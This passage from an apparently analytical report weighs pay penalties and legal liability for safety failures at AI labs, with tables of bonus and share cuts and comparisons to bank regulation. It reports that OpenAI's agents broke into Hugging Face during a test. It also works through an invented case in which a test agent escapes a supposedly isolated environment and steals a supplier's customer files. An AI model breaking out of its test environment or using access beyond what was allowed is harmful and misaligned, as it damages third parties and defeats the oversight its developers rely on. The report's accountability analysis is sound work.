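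Staff turnover makes it harder to name an owner. On 10 July 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving after a reorganisation that combined the safety and research teams. Saachi Jain became interim head, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face over the following three days, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that they were its own, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts.

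Heidecke's departure cannot have been a response to the break-in, which had not yet happened, and OpenAI has not said that either he or Jain was at fault. But if the company had made the head of safety systems strictly accountable for breaches during tests, Jain would have taken responsibility for a test environment that others had designed before May. Heidecke had held the job while OpenAI made many of the earlier decisions, but would have been leaving when the breach occurred. He had taken over in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to help found another AI company.

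The reorganisation would have made it even harder to say who was responsible. Jain reports to Mia Glaese, who took on a wider role covering both research and safety. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". A register of owners that the lab updates once a year would be out of date much of the time.

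A lab could reduce the problem by making each person answer for the decisions they made in the role, and by requiring a signed handover that lists open faults. The new owner might have 60 days to review the work before answering for problems the previous owner left. To stop people escaping a penalty by resigning, the lab could let a departing owner keep some unvested shares for another year or two, subject to malus, as ANZ did with departing executives.

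These changes make the scheme fairer but more complicated. The board would have to work out when each mistake was made and whether the handover mentioned it, which is much of the investigation that strict accountability was supposed to avoid.

### Making executives personally liable

In 2026 several people argued that AI executives should face consequences in court as well as in their pay. Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI, made this case in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026). Tsetis co-founded a food-supplement company and says personal liability for its products made him look for risks that were not on any checklist. He points out that an AI executive can be held responsible for misstating revenue to investors, but stands to make billions from decisions that endanger the public, at no personal risk.

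Tsetis does not want to punish every failure. Executives would face consequences if they released a system they knew to be seriously dangerous, if they underfunded or ignored their safety teams, or if they hid problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the law should be civil or criminal. Under this standard, the head of deployment in the hospital leak would probably face no consequences, because nobody had told them about the permission fault.

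American food and drug law is stricter. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rats and mice in a Baltimore warehouse. He was fined only $250. Acme had about 36,000 employees, and Park had asked subordinates to deal with the problem. The court held that prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, but not that he knew about it or took part in it. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence.

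Most American proposals on AI liability apply only to companies. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products help people commit crimes (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, 2026). The GUARD Act of 2025 would create new crimes for companies whose chatbots produce or solicit sexual content with minors (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The cited descriptions of these three proposals don't mention executives.

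The Trump administration also favours liability, mainly under existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether the developer or the business using the model should pay for damage the model causes. Both are usually companies, so neither answer would by itself cost an executive any money.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, may go further. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*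 (葉, 2026). Murphy said that executives could face prison.

Whether the bill could make the head of deployment liable depends on who counts as a developer. If the term means only the company that built the agent, the bill would not do so by itself. Hawley told a Senate hearing that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", but his announced plan referred to AI firms and users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

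Another obstacle under current hacking law is that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that after several such incidents, companies can no longer claim not to know that their agents might do this.

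That argument works better against a company than against an individual. A company's staff may together have all the relevant knowledge, while no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not. A law that applied to anyone who "should have known" would cover more people, since a prosecutor could ask why a senior leader had no way of receiving that information.

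Personal liability might cost an executive less than it seems, because companies often insure executives against it and agree to cover their legal costs. A lab that wanted the named person to bear the loss would have to state in the award terms that it would not refund the penalty through a later bonus or a larger grant of shares.

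## How would each penalty treat the same failure at an AI lab?

A second invented case makes it possible to compare the three penalties in dollars. A lab wants to know how well a new AI agent can break into computers, and 40 people in research, engineering, policy and leadership prepare the test. The agent should have no way to reach the internet, but the test machines still have a connection to outside systems. All four groups contributed to the mistake:

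- The researchers assumed that the machines were isolated because all the earlier ones had been. The head of research emailed the head of engineering to ask, and the answer was yes.
- An engineer took the network setting "restricted" to mean no outside connections. It actually allowed connections to a list of approved suppliers.
- A policy reviewer ticked "isolated" on the approval form without asking for evidence.
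- The chief executive had shortened the preparation from six weeks to three, and the lost weeks would have included a test of the connection.

On the second night the agent breaks into a supplier's network and copies its customer files.

The lab had made a senior engineer the owner of the test environment, with the power to postpone the test by up to a week. The owner accepted the colleague's reading of the setting. The head of engineering claims to have warned the chief executive that the shorter schedule would leave out the connection test. The chief executive claims to have asked what the schedule would leave out and heard of nothing important. Nobody else was in the room, and neither wrote anything down.

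| Group | Staff, including the head | Bonus for each member | Bonus for the head | Group's bonuses | Group's unvested shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 13 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 | $30 million |
| Engineering | 15 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $850,000 | $34 million |
| Policy | 8 | $40,000 | $120,000 | $400,000 | $16 million |
| Leadership | 4 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1 million | $40 million |
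| Total | 40 | | | $3 million | $120 million |

Everyone's unvested shares are worth 40 times their bonus, so an ordinary engineer has $2 million of them. That is not unusually high for the industry, since OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 alone, according to Fortune (2026).

### Who loses what

The collective penalty cuts the $3 million bonus pool by 20%, or $600,000. If the lab spreads the cut evenly, everyone loses a fifth of their bonus. But managers often decide how to divide a pool, so a head of engineering with $170,000 less to give out could protect a favourite and cut everyone else's bonus by more.

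Suppose that under the reasonable-steps review, the lab's pay terms take half the bonus of a head who left a gap that a competent person would have closed, and the whole bonus of a head who knowingly removed a safeguard. Outside directors review the heads of research, engineering and policy, and the chief executive, who heads the leadership group. The head of research loses nothing because they have the email. The head of engineering loses $75,000 for never requiring a second person to check network settings. The head of policy loses $60,000 because they knew that reviewers ticked the box without evidence. The directors can't tell who is right about the conversation, so the chief executive keeps the full $400,000, but would have lost all of it if the warning had been in an email.

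The named owner simply loses a $50,000 bonus.

| Person | 20% pool cut | Reasonable-steps review | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $80,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Three other leaders | $40,000 each | Nothing | Nothing |
| Head of research | $30,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Head of engineering | $30,000 | $75,000 | Nothing |
| Head of policy | $24,000 | $60,000 | Nothing |
| Owner of the test environment | $10,000 | Nothing | $50,000 |
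| 25 other researchers and engineers | $10,000 each | Nothing | Nothing |
| Seven other policy staff | $8,000 each | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | $600,000 | $135,000 | $50,000 |

Eight people contributed to the failure: two researchers who wrote the test tasks, the engineer who misread the setting, the owner, the policy reviewer, the heads of engineering and policy, and the chief executive. The pool cut takes a total of $182,000 from these eight and $418,000 from the other 32 people, so about 70% of the money comes from people who had no part in the failure.

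| | 20% pool cut | Reasonable-steps review | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab must prove | That the failure happened, and who shared the pool | What each head knew, did and should have done | That the failure happened, and who owned the environment |
| Who may be wrongly punished | The 32 people who had no part in it | A careful head who kept no records | The owner, who pays alone for a mistake that eight people made |
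| Who may be wrongly spared | Nobody entirely, but the eight lose no larger a share than anyone else | The chief executive, if the warning was real | The other seven contributors |
| Research next time | Might ask for proof of isolation | Asks by email | Leaves the question to the owner |
| Engineering next time | Might test the connection | Has a second person check settings | The owner tests the connection |
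| Policy next time | Might ask for evidence | Rejects forms without evidence | Relies on the owner's signature |
| Leadership next time | Allows slightly more time | Asks what a shorter schedule leaves out, or avoids putting the question in writing | Sets the schedule as before |

The predictions in the lower rows are guesses, but the pool cut may do better here than the free-riding result suggests. If testing the connection cut the chance of a failure by five percentage points, it would save an engineer $500 in expected pay, which is plenty for perhaps ten minutes' work. The obstacle is that each group thinks another group has already tested it, and a smaller bonus doesn't correct that belief.

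Unfortunately, the review could encourage the chief executive to discuss the next schedule in person, because an undocumented conversation saved them $400,000. But the head of engineering will now put the next warning in writing, which should help.

### When shares are worth far more than bonuses

A 20% bonus cut equals 0.5% of the value of each person's unvested shares, and a share price can move that much in a morning. Based on EconoTimes' figures, a $10,000 cut would be about 0.06% of the value of the average Anthropic employee's unvested RSUs at the offer price.

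The problem is clearer for the chief executive, who would still gain from rushing under either penalty. Suppose that finishing three weeks early adds 1% to the share price but raises the chance of a serious failure by ten percentage points, and that a failure would cut the price by 5%. The chief executive's $16 million of unvested shares would gain $160,000 from the early finish and lose an expected $80,000 from the extra risk, a net gain of $80,000. The threat of the pool cut reduces that gain by $8,000, and the threat of losing the whole bonus reduces it by $40,000.

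To remove the incentive, the lab has to put some of the shares at risk as well. If *g* is the price gain from rushing, *p* the added chance of failure and *f* the fall in price after a failure, the fraction of unvested shares at risk must be at least *g*/*p* − *f*. Here that is 1%/10% − 5%, or 5% of the shares, worth $800,000. If rushing raised the chance of failure by only two percentage points, the fraction would be 45%, or $7.2 million. Deterring staff from taking small added risks therefore requires very large penalties, even if the lab discovers every failure and always imposes the cut.

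Applying the 5% cut to everyone would cost staff $6 million in total. An ordinary engineer would lose $100,000, twice a full year's bonus, and most of those losing that much would have had no part in the mistake. Taking the penalty from shares instead of bonuses makes it large enough to notice, but also makes the unfairness of a collective cut much harder to ignore.

For the leaders of a real lab, the gap between cash and shares can be even wider. Dario and Daniela Amodei each earn a salary of $1.4 million, and Anthropic gave each of them about 2.9 million RSUs in 2026, according to Gerut. Each grant was worth about $244 million at the offer price, so losing a year's salary would cost either of them less than 1% as much as losing the grant.

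A fall in the share price also penalizes staff less once they can sell their shares, because a later failure can't reduce the money they have already taken out. Fore reported that everyone at Anthropic except the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the day of the listing, and can sell a further 35% once the company has published its 2026 results.

### An owner who cannot delay the test, or can leave

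Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that the test machines are connected to the outside. If the owner can postpone the test, they can spend a day checking and avoid an expected loss of $5,000. Otherwise they can't avoid that expected loss, and they would reasonably ask for an extra $5,000 a year to accept the role. The lab would then pay out in extra salary what it expected to take back in penalties.

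Formal authority to delay may not be enough. Sharma suggests that investors check whether the authority to pause a release at Anthropic still holds after a missed revenue target. In the invented lab, the owner is allowed to postpone the test by a week, but a senior engineer in that role might never do so after hearing the chief executive demand a faster schedule. One remedy is to make anyone who overrules the owner take over the penalty. If one of the other leaders refused a delay, that leader would have $200,000 at stake instead of the owner's $50,000.

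An owner with an outside offer is harder to hold to the bargain. Quartz describes "ferocious competition" for AI talent, and a rival could replace the $2 million of unvested shares that the owner would forfeit by leaving. A larger penalty might give the owner more reason to leave. If the owner stood to lose $1 million of shares and noticed the open connection on the first day, accepting the rival's offer could look safer than reporting the fault. Exempting faults that staff report early would give the owner a reason to stay and report it.

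UK banking rules cover part of this problem. The PRA's *Remuneration* (2025) lets a bank reduce buy-outs, the awards that compensate recruits for pay they gave up elsewhere. It also tells banks to freeze the vesting of awards while an employee is under investigation. If the owner's $2 million vested in equal quarterly instalments over two years, $500,000 would vest during a six-month investigation without a freeze, and malus could no longer reduce it. But a freeze can't stop a rival from offering replacement shares, and AI labs have no common rule that would make those shares subject to a penalty for a failure at the previous lab.

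### What bank regulators advise

Bank regulators in Britain and Australia expect firms to use both shared and individual pay cuts, but give no formula for dividing a penalty between them. The FCA's *General guidance on the application of ex-post risk adjustment to variable remuneration* (2023) covers pay cuts that follow an actual failure. Firms can apply these cuts to the whole bonus pool, to groups of employees and to individuals, with the main focus on individuals. The FCA considers collective cuts appropriate when failings are widespread, or when the firm wants the bonus pool to cover all or much of the cost of fines and compensation.

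The hypothetical failure counts as widespread because all four groups contributed to it. The cut could be much larger than 20% if it were based on the failure's cost. If the lab paid the supplier $2 million in compensation and took all of it from the bonus pool, everyone would lose two thirds of their bonus.

The FCA also wants collective cuts to fall mainly on the parts of the firm where the failure occurred. It holds the business primarily responsible for meeting standards and expects cuts for checking functions, such as compliance, to reflect this. A lab that treated its policy team as a checking function might take 30% from leadership, 20% from engineering, 12% from research and 10% from policy. The total would still be $600,000, but leadership would pay half instead of a third.

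When a failure is "collective or pervasive", the PRA allows a firm to cut its whole pool or the pools of particular units, cut individuals' pay, or do both. It also expects banks to break each senior manager's responsibilities into documented tasks and to consider success or failure in those tasks when setting variable pay. Documented tasks would have helped the directors in the invented case. If the chief executive's tasks had included recording which checks a shorter schedule left out, the missing record would itself have been a failure, regardless of whose account of the conversation was right.

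Australia's banking regulator, APRA, adds a safeguard against scapegoating. According to its *Prudential practice guide CPG 511 Remuneration* (2026), a firm that cuts junior employees' pay should consider whether executives responsible for the same area should lose pay too. A board that took $50,000 from the named owner would then have to consider cutting the pay of the head of engineering and the chief executive. APRA also suggests that boards take inaction into account, record their decisions whether or not they cut pay, and draw up a scale of severity with example cases, which a lab with few past failures would have to invent at first.

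The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, says less about shared cuts but more about judging individuals. The factors in its guidance on misconduct, FSB (2018), include a person's rank, how close they were to the events, and what they did or could have done to prevent them. The FSB and APRA both warn firms not to undo a cut through another part of someone's pay. An AI lab could easily do this, since next year's share award could replace an engineer's lost $10,000 without anyone noticing.

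These documents describe what regulators consider good practice, which banks have not always found easy to follow. In a letter to the chairs of banks' pay committees, the FCA (2016) noted progress but found that individual in-year cuts and collective ones were still not transparent enough. UK policy is also becoming less prescriptive for some firms. Under a consultation proposal described by the law firm DWF, many investment firms could still use malus and clawback but would no longer have to.

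A lab that combines cuts also needs to decide how they add up. Suppose the head of engineering has a $150,000 bonus and faces both the 20% shared cut and the 50% individual cut. They lose $105,000 if the lab takes both cuts from the original bonus, $90,000 if it applies the individual cut to what remains after the shared one, and $75,000 if it counts the shared cut towards the individual one. The FCA asks firms to record what each employee loses for each incident, which would at least show which method the board had used.

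### Three combined designs

The lab could follow ANZ and make a shared cut to leaders' bonuses, then adjust it for each person. Suppose the four members of the leadership group and the three other heads each lose 20% of their bonuses, and the heads of engineering and policy lose 50% because of what the directors found. If the 50% includes the shared cut, the total is $365,000, none of which comes from the 33 people below the heads.

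The chief executive loses $80,000 even though the directors can't settle the argument about the warning. This is an advantage over the reasonable-steps review, which took nothing. But the head of research loses $30,000 despite asking the right question, and three leaders lose $40,000 each for a schedule they may not have discussed. The design's main weakness is that it gives each leader less reason to be careful, because being careful doesn't spare them the shared cut.

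Naming an owner for each handover would put the penalty closer to the points where the groups misunderstood one another. An engineer could answer for what research passes to engineering, a policy reviewer for what engineering passes to policy, and an executive for any change to the schedule. Each would need one piece of evidence before letting work continue:

- the researchers' written assumptions about the test machines
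- a record of a test machine trying and failing to reach an outside address
- a list of the checks that the new schedule leaves out.

If all three owners let the work continue without the evidence and each lost a full bonus, they would lose $50,000, $40,000 and $200,000, or $290,000 in total. The directors would only have to check whether the evidence existed. The failed connection attempt is the most useful piece of evidence, because it would have exposed the misread setting whatever anyone believed "restricted" meant. All three would need the power to stop the work until they had the evidence.

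This design's main weakness is the number of handovers. Four groups form six pairs, and ten groups form 45. A lab could not sensibly name an owner for every pair, so it would have to guess which ones matter, and the next failure might involve a pair it left out. Schedule changes would be especially easy to miss, because people don't usually think of a new deadline as a handover.

The lab could also presume that each of the four heads failed to take reasonable steps, and let them rebut this with evidence. The heads of engineering and policy would lose $75,000 and $60,000, as before. The chief executive would lose half their bonus, or $200,000, because they have no record of asking what the shorter schedule left out. They would not lose all of it, because a missing record doesn't prove they knowingly removed a safeguard. The total would be $335,000, compared with $135,000 when the directors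 had to prove the case.

The presumption's main weakness is that it also penalizes careful leaders whose records are missing. Suppose the directors review five careful leaders and five careless ones over several years, and two in each group have no useful records. If the directors carry the burden of proof, the two careless leaders without records keep their bonuses. Shifting the burden to the leaders prevents this, but the two careful leaders without records then lose half of their bonuses.

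Careful and careless leaders would both soon learn to keep records. It takes ten seconds to email a colleague and ask whether the machines are isolated. The head of research did that and received a confident but wrong answer. The directors would still have to decide whether a competent person would have asked to see proof.
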